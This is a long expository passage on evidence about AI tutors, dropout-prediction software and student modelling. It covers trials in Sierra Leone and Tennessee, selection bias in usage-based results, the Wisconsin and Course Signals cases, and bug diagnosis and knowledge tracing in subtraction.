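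Classes assigned to Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a wide plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that pupils in similar countries usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year, so the figure in years depends as much on slow normal progress as on Gemini's effect.

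Pupils who started with stronger mathematics benefited more. The estimated gain rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in a pupil's first score, so a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a pupil one below would gain about 0.06. The average gain does not show this difference. Google suspects that a lack of motivation, reading skills and digital skills held weaker pupils back, but a mathematics test cannot show which of these was responsible.

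Some pupils are also missing from the data. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, which normally means those with results at both the start and the end. The test scores cannot show why some pupils missed the final test or what happened to them.

The control classes had no Gemini lessons, tablets or pair work of this kind, although their teachers had the same training. The gain is therefore an effect of the whole package, rather than of Gemini alone. Google acknowledges this and describes the teachers' contribution as essential.

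### Results only for those who used the product

All three trials compared everyone who received access, whether or not they used the product, with everyone who did not. Companies often report results only for pupils who used the product as recommended. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) lists studies of four mathematics programs that found gains of 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations among such pupils. The largest gain came from a study of Khan Academy in 99 school districts, where only 4.7 percent of pupils met the recommended minimum of 30 minutes a week.

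Even if Khan Academy caused the whole gain of 0.26 for those pupils, the average gain across all pupils would be only about 0.01 if the rest gained nothing. The gain may also come from a selection effect. Suppose a program teaches nothing, and 200 of 1,000 pupils are especially keen and improve by 0.40 standard deviations more than the others each year whether or not they use it. Forty of the keen pupils and 10 of the others use the program as recommended.

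| Pupils | Number | Keen pupils among them | Average extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it as recommended | 50 | 40 | 0.32 |
| Used it less or not at all | 950 | 160 | 0.07 |

The comparison makes a worthless program appear to have a benefit of 0.25 standard deviations. Comparing only pupils with the same earlier test scores would not remove this apparent benefit if keenness affects how fast pupils improve and those scores don't fully capture keenness. Random assignment would remove it, because both groups would contain about the same share of keen pupils.

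Real users sometimes differ from other pupils in this way. Holt cites a study of the program Zearn in Washington, D.C., in which heavy users were more likely to come from wealthier areas, though the Khan Academy study found no particular pattern. In a Stanford study described in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), pupils who logged on to an AI reading tutor were more likely to be high performers already. Average use was two to ten minutes a week, although the provider recommended at least 30. Support from a person added only one to four minutes.

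American rules on federal aid for schools in poor areas do little to expose the problem. According to Holt, schools must choose interventions with evidence from at least 300 pupils, whatever share of all pupils those 300 represent. With 4.7 percent of pupils using a program as recommended, a company could find 300 such users among about 6,400 pupils and leave the other 6,100 out of its evidence.

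#### Estimates adjusted for participation

Randomised trials can estimate the effect on participants more reliably than comparisons of eager users with everyone else. If the programme has no effect on those who don't take part, researchers can divide the average effect by the difference in participation that random assignment produced. In Tennessee, the average effect of 0.08 in the second year corresponds to 0.14 for a full year of participation. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of pupils reached the intended 12 hours, and the estimated effect of doing so was 0.38.

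The companies' own accounts blur this distinction. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan prefers the 0.14 figure and explains that the researchers looked only at pupils who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low reject that kind of comparison. Pupils leave remedial sessions when their scores improve enough, so counting only those who remain would leave out some of the programme's successes and make it look worse than it was.

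Ghahramani similarly describes the larger estimate for Sierra Leone as the gain in classes that met the 12-hour target. The same article contrasts the 69 percent who reached the target with the 5 percent typical of voluntary educational software. But teachers in Sierra Leone scheduled the sessions during lessons, so the 69 percent mostly shows that teachers carried out the plan and pupils attended.

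#### Why the other pupils did not use it

Results that cover only pupils who used a product as recommended leave out most of the pupils for whom it failed, and so hide why it failed. Holt describes several reasons. Some teachers never built the software into their lessons. One pupil did not understand the instruction to "isolate the variable" and clicked each answer in turn. In another classroom, the program counted watching an explanatory video as a hint and deducted points, so few pupils watched the videos they needed.

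Pupils may also give up on a tutor that responds to the wrong problem. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* quotes a parent in New Mexico whose daughter stumbled over the word "usually" while using the reading tutor Amira. The program had her define the word, but she already knew what it meant and was struggling to read it. Amira's chief executive says independent teams have repeatedly found positive effects. Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford, says researchers' main finding about AI tutors is that few pupils use them.

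A company that advertises results only for pupils who use its product as much as recommended has little reason to investigate such problems, because pupils who stop don't affect the figure. It has more reason to if a school also looks at usage. Barshay reports that half of the 6,000 Arizona pupils who tried Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, solved at least two problems a week, but only 6 percent used it for half an hour a week. The pupils who solved that many problems scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less, though they may simply have been more motivated.

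Low use led Khan Academy to examine why its tutor was failing. Its leaders acknowledged that many students struggled to formulate questions, and in 2026 it redesigned the site so that Khanmigo joins in during practice without being asked. That may not be enough to get pupils to respond. When the chat window began opening by default in Tennessee in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it, even after a mistake.

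## Do systems that predict dropout show why learners leave?

Schools and colleges also use software built to find learners who are likely to fail. These dropout predictors are the strongest counterexample to the claim that success metrics give no reason to model failure, since institutions buy them in large part because of pressure to raise completion rates. Education Next's *Big Data on Campus* (2021) cites an estimate that 1,400 American colleges and universities had invested in such software. But most predictors model who will leave, and sometimes when, rather than why. Staff usually learn the reasons by talking to the students.

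### How a predictor is built

A developer starts with a label, a rule for sorting past learners into those who left and those who did not. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (Glandorf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counted students at the University of California, Irvine as dropouts if they had taken no courses for at least four terms in a row and had no degree. This label does not record why they left.

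The developer then chooses features, the facts about each learner that the program may use. Glandorf and colleagues took theirs from the university's records of 33,133 students, including family background, school results, college grades and course loads. They left out surveys of motivation because they cost too much and few students answer them (only 9 percent in one study they cite). Such surveys would have brought the data closer to students' reasons for leaving.

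Training produces a formula that turns the features into a risk score. Irvine's best model gave a randomly chosen dropout a higher risk score than a randomly chosen student who did not drop out 83 percent of the time when it used data up to the end of the first year, and 91 percent of the time with another year of data. The first-year model was right for 90 percent of students, only slightly more than the 87 percent it would have got right by predicting that nobody would leave.

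In the last step, the software issues an alert for every learner whose score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off the developer has picked. Wisconsin schools received a list of their pupils twice a year with a green, yellow or red mark beside each name, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

Some predictors also estimate when a learner will leave. They calculate a hazard h for each week, the chance that a student who is still enrolled will leave in that week. The risk of leaving by week t is then

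r(t) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazard of dropping out is 2 percent every week, the risk of dropping out within ten weeks is 18 percent, and if the hazard is 4 percent, the risk is 34 percent.

da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics*, compared 14 models on 32,593 enrolments at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. Students withdrew from 22.7 percent of these. Five models updated their estimates every week, and nine used only the student's background and activity in the first four weeks.

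The researchers examined four of those nine models more closely. The most useful feature was the number of clicks on the course website in one model, and the number of weeks in which the student was active in the other three. In all four, removing the early activity data reduced accuracy more than removing the background data. But even the best of the nine correctly predicted which of two students would leave first only about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

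In this benchmark, students count as dropouts only if they have a recorded withdrawal. Those who stay to the end and fail the course therefore do not count as dropouts, although a college trying to understand failure would want to know about both groups.

### Why a good predictor need not be a cause

Suppose one student cannot follow the algebra and another has started working nights, and both stop opening the course website in week three. The drop in clicks predicts that both will leave, but it isn't the reason they leave. If the college required every student to click through ten pages a week, both students might comply and still leave, and clicks would predict dropout less well. Da Silva and colleagues caution that early activity does not by itself show why students drop out.

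Dutta (2026) points out in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* that the best predictors are often things a college cannot change, such as earlier grades. Even when a college can change a predictor, doing so may not affect dropout as the correlation suggests. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) compared students who narrowly failed their first course with students who narrowly passed. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a difference in later dropout probably comes from the fail itself. Those who narrowly failed were less likely to leave over the next one or two years. Failing did not appear to cause these borderline students to leave, though it can still be a useful warning sign if students who fail tend to be struggling in other ways.

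*Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) tries to establish a cause by estimating the effect of low early progress on dropout among students who had enrolled in similar numbers of subjects and had similar course loads. The data don't include individual students' social or economic background, so poverty could cause both the slow progress and the dropout. The paper argues that this is unlikely to explain the result, because a hidden factor would have to make both about seven times as likely.

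That is a demanding threshold, but the comparison is weak for some students. The model gave some of them a 99.9 percent chance of low progress, so there are hardly any similar students who progressed well to compare them with. Even if low progress does cause dropout, a college would still have to find out what caused the low progress to know whether a student needed a bridging module or evening classes.

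### Wisconsin's statewide scores

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, race and family income, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using the records of about 215,000 eighth-graders.

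The state set a cut-off of 78.5 percent and allowed for an error of about 3 points either way. Pupils scoring below about 75.5 percent were high-risk, those above about 81.5 percent were low-risk, and the rest were moderate.

| Risk label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11% | just under 70% |
| Moderate | 6% | 83% |
| Low | 83% | 97% |

The labels sorted pupils well. A randomly chosen graduate had a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate 80 percent of the time. But more than two thirds of the pupils marked high-risk graduated on time, some of them perhaps because they had received help.

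Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped pupils by comparing those just on either side of a cut-off, who differ in little but their label. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6. The effect of being labelled moderate rather than low risk was smaller and equally uncertain, so the system may have helped a good deal or not at all.

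*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what Wisconsin schools did after seeing the scores. This is partly why the state could not learn from almost a decade of predictions which kind of help worked for which pupils.

Randomised trials of similar systems have found modest effects. One trial covered about 38,000 pupils at 73 schools in three Midwestern states. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure in the same trial. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

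#### Schools or pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual risk scores. They trained one model on all the features and another only on school and district data, such as size, average test scores and local income. Among the 11 percent of pupils that each model rated most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time for the full model and 68 percent for the school and district model.

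They argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, either list yields 5 extra graduates for every 100 pupils on it. This result depends on help working equally well for anyone who is not already very likely to graduate. If help instead led a quarter of those who would otherwise not graduate to do so, the list based on individual scores would yield about 10 extra graduates per 100 pupils, and the list from the school-level model about 8.

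School-level targeting also needs less data and suits remedies that apply to a whole school, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup that the approach offered "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Its main drawback is that it overlooks struggling pupils in good schools.

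School-level information also comes a little closer to a cause, since it directs attention to poverty and limited resources instead of a pupil's record, but it does not show what any one school lacks. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that finding pupils at risk is easier than helping them, because too few remedies reliably work.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, telling districts it wanted to explore tools better suited to current needs. The department has since reported that a record 92 percent of pupils graduated on time in 2024–25. This rate is not evidence about the effect of the withdrawal, because most of those pupils were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when schools still received the scores.

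### Unequal errors and what they decide

The Wisconsin scores were too low for most pupils, especially white pupils. Among pupils whose real graduation rate was 80 percent, white pupils had scores of around 35 percent and non-white pupils around 60 percent. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have helped white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally at risk.

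Denisa Gándara and colleagues found errors in the other direction in *Inside the Black Box* (2024), which used a national survey to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree. The models wrongly predicted failure for 21 percent of Hispanic and 19 percent of Black students who earned a degree, compared with 12 percent of white and 6 percent of Asian students who earned one. Among students who did not earn a degree, the models wrongly predicted success for 73 percent of Asian and 65 percent of white students, compared with 33 percent of Black and 28 percent of Hispanic students.

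How the institution uses the prediction determines which students these errors harm. If an adviser uses it to offer tutoring, the Black student who would have graduated anyway gets unnecessary help, and the white student who is about to leave gets none. If an admissions office uses it to choose applicants, or an adviser uses it to steer students towards easier subjects, the Black student loses an opportunity.

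Removing race from the data does little to solve the problem. The Education Next study tested six models on 331,254 community college students in Virginia and found that leaving out demographic features hardly changed their accuracy. Grades carry much of the same information, since Black students averaged 2.13 and other students 2.63. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction systems perpetuate the stigma attached to dropouts however accurate they are.

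Individual students' scores also depend on which model the developer chooses. All six Virginia models were about equally accurate, ranking a random graduate above a random non-graduate 88 to 90 percent of the time. Yet XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, gave a high-risk rating to only 60 percent of the students whom a simple linear model rated high-risk. The choice of model could therefore determine whether a student gets a call from an adviser.

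Nevada gives schools extra funding for at-risk pupils, whom it used to identify by family income. It then switched to a score from the software company Infinite Campus that estimates how likely each pupil is to graduate, and counted only pupils with the lowest scores. The New York Times reported in *Nevada Asked A.I. Which Students Need Help* (2024) that the number of pupils classed as at-risk fell from more than 270,000 to fewer than 65,000. Some schools with many poor pupils lost money they had relied on.

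Paying for low scores also creates an awkward incentive. If a school uses the extra money to improve attendance and its pupils' scores rise as a result, some pupils no longer count as at risk, and the school loses the money that paid for the improvement. Basing the funding on family income avoids this problem, because a school can hardly influence income, but it identifies many pupils who would graduate without extra help.

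### The Course Signals dispute

Purdue University in Indiana piloted one of the first college systems, Course Signals, in 2007. It combined students' grades, academic history and background with their activity on the course website, and showed each student a red, yellow or green light. Instructors could then send students advice, such as studying differently or visiting a help centre.

In a 2012 article in EDUCAUSE Review, Purdue staff reported that 87 percent of students who had taken at least one course with Signals were still at Purdue or had graduated after four years, compared with 69 percent of those who had taken none. Among students who had taken two or more such courses, the figure was 93 percent. The university later claimed that two courses were a "magic number" that raised the graduation rate by 21 percent.

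*Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (2013), a post by the educational technologist Mike Caulfield on his blog Hapgood, offered another explanation. Students who stay longer take more courses, so they have more chances to take one that uses Signals. Suppose a quarter of all courses use it. A student who takes four courses and leaves after one term has a 26 percent chance of taking at least two with Signals, compared with 76 percent for a student who stays for the year and takes ten. (Caulfield's post gives 16 percent for the first student, but its other figures imply 26.)

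If 200 of 1,000 students leave after the first term and Signals has no effect at all, these chances produce the following result.

| Signals courses taken | Stayed for the year | Left after one term | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 605 | 52 | 92% |
| None or one | 195 | 148 | 57% |

A system with no effect on retention would still appear to raise it by 35 points because of a selection effect: the students with two or more Signals courses are mostly those who had already stayed. In *A Simple, Less Mathematical Way to Understand the Course Signals Issue*, Caulfield wrote that students may be "taking more Course Signals courses because they persist", not the reverse. He compared it to finding that people who have had more car accidents live longer.

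If his explanation was right, the retention advantage of taking a single Signals course would disappear as more courses adopted the system. When few courses used it, having taken even one would suggest that a student had stayed a while. Once many did, most early leavers would have taken one too. In the 2007 cohort, 97 percent of students with one Signals course returned for a second year, compared with 83 percent of those with none. By the 2009 cohort, the two groups left at the same rate.

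Alfred Essa, who worked for the publisher McGraw Hill, then ran a simulation in which students received chocolates instead of Signals courses. According to e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless*, the chocolates appeared to raise retention about as much as Signals did. Matthew Pistilli of Purdue replied that the university had done "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates", as the education writer Stephen Downes reported.

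The critics did not dispute Purdue's earlier finding that students got better grades in courses that used Signals. In one statistics course, 14 percent of students got a D or F, compared with 31 percent in an earlier term with the same instructor. Main and Griffith (2019), in *From SIGNALS to success?*, used a stronger method, comparing changes in courses that adopted the system with changes in other courses. Using about 25,000 course records from a large Midwestern university, they found that the system raised weaker students' grades and made them less likely to fail.

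It is still unknown whether Signals kept students in college. e-Literate's *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems* points out that the critics had shown only that Purdue's comparison could not settle the question, not that Signals had failed. A simple fix would have been to compare only students who had completed the same number of courses.

### Advisers and alerts at Georgia State

Georgia State University in Atlanta has the best-known success. In 2012 it launched a system that checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against about 800 risk factors and alerts an adviser when a student goes off course. The university reports that graduation rates then rose and that gaps between ethnic and income groups narrowed sharply.

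But the university changed several things at once. It hired more advisers, so that students heard from a person within about 48 hours of an alert. It also gave small grants to students who were on track academically but owed the university a modest sum. A record of an unpaid bill shows staff how to help a student, which a high risk score does not. Dutta concludes that the predictive model was the smallest part of the system.

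A randomised trial tested the approach at Georgia State and ten other public universities. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) followed more than 10,000 students who had low incomes or whose parents had not been to college. Half were assigned an extra adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students, to help them plan their degrees and respond to alerts. After six years, 70 percent of each group had graduated. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the long-term follow-up, judged the study well conducted.

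Georgia State was the exception, with 68 percent of students who received the extra advising graduating, compared with 61 percent of the others. Black students accounted for nearly all of the gain. Among them, 70 percent of those with the extra advising graduated, compared with 55 percent of those without it. Black students also had more contact with the advisers than other students, although neither the programme nor the university's alerts took race into account.

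If the programme had no effect at any of the 11 universities, there would still be about an 18 percent chance that at least one would show a difference as statistically strong as Georgia State's. But a real effect at Georgia State is more plausible because it was the only university to keep the programme going for all six years. The others stopped after three, and several never managed to offer every part of it.

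Even a real effect would be weak evidence about prediction, because the trial at Georgia State mostly compared more advising with less. The university had been tracking all its undergraduates since 2012, so the control group's advisers had alerts too.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined what the extra advisers did. Five advisers at Georgia State logged 5,269 meetings over four years, choosing from a list of 20 actions that included correcting a student's timetable and suggesting career counselling. The researchers compared students who looked alike in the university's data and checked whether the advisers' choices were still related to how those students later fared. If so, the advisers may have known something that was not in the data.

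Five kinds of action passed this test, and the researchers estimate that about two thirds of all actions were plausibly targeted in this way. The test cannot prove targeting, because an action that helps every student equally would also be related to later results. The advisers' written comments are more direct evidence, because they mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans, which an algorithm using only administrative records would miss.

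These logs come unusually close to recording why students struggle but, like most others, they don't record the reasons systematically. The list of 20 items covers what the adviser did, while the reasons appear mainly in 1,888 optional comments, about one for every three meetings. A second list, of the problems advisers were trying to solve, would let the university count the causes and compare how well each remedy worked for each cause.

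### Different kinds of leaver in online courses

Massive open online courses have very low completion rates, but many of the people who do not finish never meant to. In *Deconstructing Disengagement* (2013), René Kizilcec, Chris Piech and Emily Schneider separated these learners from others in three Stanford computer science courses. For each stage of a course, they recorded whether a learner did the assessment on time, did it late, only watched videos or took no part. They then used a clustering program to group learners with similar histories.

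Learners followed four patterns. Completing learners did most of the assessments. Auditing learners followed the course through its videos but did few assessments. Disengaging learners did assessments at first and then stopped. Sampling learners watched a video or two, often at the start of the course, and left.

The mix of learners varied greatly between courses. In a high-school-level course, 39 percent were sampling and 28 percent were disengaging. In a graduate-level course, 80 percent were sampling and only 6 percent were disengaging. The graduate course had a much lower completion rate, but a far smaller share of its learners had started the work and given up.

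A predictor trained only to separate completers from everyone else would flag all three other groups. Sending them all the same reminder would waste effort on people who had seen what they came for, and might do little for the disengaging learners. If the course team can tell the groups apart, it can see where help might be worth offering.

The groups do not show what help to offer, because they describe learners' behaviour and not its causes. When the researchers surveyed learners about why they had disengaged, common answers were personal commitments, conflicts with work and the course's workload, which click records do not contain.

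## Can software represent why a learner is wrong, and does it help to know?

A wrong answer often shows how the learner arrived at it, whereas a learner who drops out may leave few clues about the reason. Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that work backwards from pupils' answers to the mistakes behind them. In a narrow subject such as subtraction, these programs can represent the causes of failure quite precisely, but it is harder to show that this improves teaching.

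### Errors as faulty procedures

Suppose a pupil works out 52 − 17 and writes 45 instead of 35. A likely explanation is that the pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger, so that 7 − 2 gives 5 and 5 − 1 gives 4. If so, the pupil carefully followed a wrong procedure rather than making a careless slip.

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, described BUGGY, a system that represents pupils' subtraction errors. They broke correct subtraction into small steps, such as comparing two digits or borrowing from the next column. They called the faulty procedure produced by replacing a correct step with a wrong one a bug. A program can run each bug on the problems a pupil has attempted and look for one that gives the same answers, right and wrong. A matching bug explains the pupil's past mistakes and lets the program predict later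 ones.

One answer is rarely enough to identify the bug. A pupil who borrows in the units column but forgets to reduce the tens digit also gets 45, because 12 − 7 is 5 and 5 − 1 is 4. The problem 62 − 18 tells the two pupils apart. The pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger writes 56, and the one who forgets to reduce the tens writes 54. (The right answer is 44.)

A teacher who sees only wrong answers can easily misjudge the cause. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic errors were random. When a column added up to 10 or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the other digit, so for 923 + 481 he wrote 114 instead of 1,404. In a word problem about a car journey, he knew to add 2,975 and 1,828 but wrote 3,191 instead of 4,803.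 The teacher saw only the answer and assumed he had trouble with word problems too. Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are remarkably good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn report that their group used BUGGY and a later program, DEBUGGY, on thousands of pupils' work to build a catalogue of subtraction bugs. They also propose that bugs arise when a pupil reaches a step they don't know how to do, such as borrowing from a zero, and improvises a way past it.

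By 1981 researchers had listed 110 basic subtraction errors. A pupil may have more than one, and pairs alone give almost 6,000 combinations, many of which produce the same answers on a short test. Pupils also make careless slips, and Kurt VanLehn found in the early 1980s that their systematic errors often changed from one test to the next. According to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992), subtraction diagnosis programs failed for about half of the children they analysed. Subtraction is also an unusually easy case, since nobody could list the faulty procedures behind a weak history essay in the same way.

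### What knowledge tracing leaves out

Many teaching programs estimate how much a learner knows without representing how the learner goes wrong. The best-known method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995. They developed it for cognitive tutors, which *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes as problem-solving environments built around models of the knowledge students are acquiring.

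For each skill, the program keeps a probability P that the learner has mastered it. It also needs a slip rate s, the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery, and a guess rate g, the chance of a right answer without mastery. After each answer it calculates a new probability P′:

after a right answer: P′ = P(1 − s) / (P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g)

after a wrong answer: P′ = Ps / (Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g))

It then allows for the chance t that the learner has picked up the skill from the attempt:

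next P = P′ + (1 − P′)t

Suppose P is 0.5, s is 0.1 and g is 0.2. A wrong answer gives P′ = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11. If t is 0.1, the learning step raises this to 0.20.

The calculation uses only whether the answer was right. The estimate therefore falls to 0.11 for a pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger, for one who forgets to reduce the tens, and for one who can subtract but misread the 7. Later answers will probably distinguish the pupil who misread the 7, since three right answers in a row raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.97. But the other two pupils' bugs both give a wrong answer to every two-digit problem that requires borrowing, so their estimates stay identical however many of these problems they do.

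A developer can narrow down a learner's difficulty by tracking borrowing separately from simpler subtraction, but this doesn't identify the specific bug in the learner's method. Cognitive tutors can also recognise some common errors from a prepared list and respond with a suitable message, but these errors count the same as any others in the knowledge-tracing formula.

Deep Knowledge Tracing, introduced in 2015, replaced the formula with a neural network that takes in a learner's whole sequence of answers. Such networks can pick up patterns that nobody specified, like a link between two skills. But *StudentSim* points out that knowledge-tracing methods generally still predict only whether the next answer will be right, and that most cannot take a tutor's explanation into account. A few newer methods predict the answer itself. Option Tracing (2021) predicts which option a learner will choose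 on a multiple-choice question, and Open-Ended Knowledge Tracing (2022) predicts the code a programming student will write.

A program trained to predict a pupil's answer can reduce its loss by distinguishing between bugs. Suppose half of a class takes the smaller digit from the larger, the other half borrows without reducing the tens, and the next question is 62 − 18. The first half will answer 56 and the second half 54. Both answers are wrong, so a program that predicts only right or wrong can predict perfectly without telling the two halves apart. A program that must predict the answer, and cannot tell them apart, can do no better than give 54 and 56 a 50 percent chance each. Its loss is then −log 0.5, or 0.69, per pupil, which it could reduce almost to zero by learning to recognise each bug from earlier answers. Both programs have the same pupil records, so whether a program learns about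 the bugs depends on what its developers train it to predict.

### Practice without progress

Software based on mastery learning keeps setting problems on a skill until the learner has mastered it. In 2013 Joseph Beck and Yue Gong pointed out that some learners never master the skill. They called this wheel-spinning and defined it as making ten attempts at a skill without getting three right answers in a row. Learners who had not mastered a skill quickly would probably never master it in the software.

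Wan and Beck's *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning* reports that learners were wheel-spinning on 31 percent of the skills they practised in a cognitive tutor for algebra and 38 percent in ASSISTments, a free online learning platform. But estimates vary widely, and EdSurge's *Persistence Is Not Always Productive* (2019) gives only about 5 percent for a set of 123,000 homework assignments.

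Which learners count as wheel-spinning also depends on the definition. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning*, compared Beck and Gong's definition with one based on knowledge tracing. Under the second definition, a learner is wheel-spinning if their predicted chance of success is still well below its maximum when another answer, right or wrong, would hardly change it. The last column of the table shows how often both definitions applied, as a share of the cases where at least one did.

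| Dataset | No three right in a row | Prediction settles too low | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, first section | 6.6% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Algebra, second section | 0.56% | 2.17% | 14.1% |
| Geometry | 10.2% | 13.2% | 41.6% |

Software can detect wheel-spinning early with very little information. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that used only the percentage of right answers so far. After four steps, 93.5 percent of the cases it flagged were wheel-spinning by the knowledge-tracing definition, and it found 77.1 percent of all such cases. That definition is itself calculated from right and wrong answers, which makes the result less impressive. Such a detector can warn a teacher that a learner is stuck, but the teacher still has to find out why.

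Wan and Beck tested one possible reason, a missing prerequisite. A student who doesn't understand equivalent fractions, for example, will struggle to add 1/3 and 1/4. The researchers used ASSISTments records from 7,591 students and an expert's list of prerequisites. Students with the weakest prerequisite knowledge were wheel-spinning 50 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those with the strongest.

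This evidence for a specific cause is weaker than it looks, because the researchers' model predicted wheel-spinning about as well when they replaced the prerequisites with two skills chosen at random. Prerequisite scores may therefore partly reflect something more general, such as ability, effort or help at home. In most cases, teachers had assigned no work on the prerequisites, so a tutor that relied on these records could not have checked whether most of its stuck learners had the knowledge they needed.

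Stuck learners often take shortcuts, such as guessing rapidly or clicking through the hints until the answer appears. Wan and Beck cite a study by Beck and Rodrigo suggesting that a lack of prior knowledge led to both these shortcuts and wheel-spinning, and that the shortcuts did not themselves cause wheel-spinning. A program that only blocked the guessing might therefore leave the learner just as stuck.

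### Does diagnosis improve teaching?

*Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students* (Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues, 1989) compared two ways of helping pupils who made errors in algebra. Error-specific remediation explained what was wrong with the pupil's method before showing the correct one, while reteaching showed only the correct method. Both helped pupils more than no tutoring, but error-specific remediation worked no better than reteaching.

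One possible reason is that the same lesson suits every error, so knowing which error a pupil made would not help in choosing a lesson. For example, a clear demonstration of borrowing in subtraction may help both a pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger and one who forgets to reduce the tens.

A study with a few dozen pupils could also easily miss a small but real benefit from diagnosis. Suppose plain reteaching corrects the errors of 50 percent of pupils and error-specific teaching corrects those of 60 percent, but the program can diagnose only half of the pupils, as Orey and Burton reported for subtraction. If the rest receive plain reteaching, the overall rate rises from 50 to 55 percent. An experiment would need about 1,560 pupils in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

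John Self, a British researcher on tutoring systems, responded to such difficulties in *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling* (1990) by arguing that a tutor can be useful without a complete model of the student. He advised designers to have the program ask students for information instead of guessing it, and not to diagnose problems the program cannot treat. By that rule, a tutor with only one lesson on borrowing does not need a catalogue of 110 errors.

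Later research better supports teaching aimed at misconceptions, although much of it concerns errors that many learners share. LearnLab, a research centre in Pittsburgh, describes a project by Julie Booth, Kenneth Koedinger and others in which algebra pupils explained what was wrong with incorrect worked solutions. Booth and colleagues reported in 2013 that incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones, seemed especially helpful for understanding concepts. The researchers chose examples of typical errors in advance, so the method did not depend on diagnosing each pupil.

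Texts that state a common misconception and then explain why it is wrong also work well. In 2022, Noah Schroeder and Aurelia Kucera combined the results of many experiments on such texts and found an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations. Here too, everyone in a group reads the same text.

Teachers' knowledge of pupils' errors also seems to matter. In a 2013 study of 181 American middle-school science teachers, Philip Sadler and colleagues asked each teacher to answer a set of test questions and predict pupils' most common wrong answer to each. On questions with one very popular wrong answer, pupils learned more if their teacher could identify both that answer and the right one. The study was observational, so these teachers may also have been better in other ways.

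The case for knowing the usual errors in a subject is therefore stronger than the case for diagnosing every learner. Learning the usual errors also takes less work, because a publisher can study a misconception once and address it in a lesson for everyone. This works less well for rare problems, such as a bug that appears in one pupil in a hundred.

### Language models as diagnosticians

A language model can read a learner's working in ordinary words and suggest what went wrong without a hand-built catalogue of bugs. In 2024 Nancy Otero, Stefania Druga and Andrew Lan tested this on 55 common algebra misconceptions, with 220 examples taken from earlier research. The model's best score for identifying the misconception was 83.9 percent, when the researchers limited the choice to one topic and took teachers' feedback into account. Ratios and proportions were difficult for the model, as they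 are for pupils.

Current models are far better at mathematics than those of 2024, which should help them find the wrong step in a pupil's working. But a model that solves problems well may still be poor at diagnosing errors. For example, the small tutor trained on a simulated student's solve rate became no better at locating mistakes. And no model can tell which bug a pupil has from the answer 45 alone, because both bugs give that answer.

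A conversational tutor can get the missing information by setting 62 − 18 as the next problem or by asking the pupil to explain each step. Self recommended this approach, and a language model can carry it out much more flexibly than the programs of his time. It still depends on pupils being willing to reply, and most pupils in the Tennessee trial rarely told Khanmigo enough.

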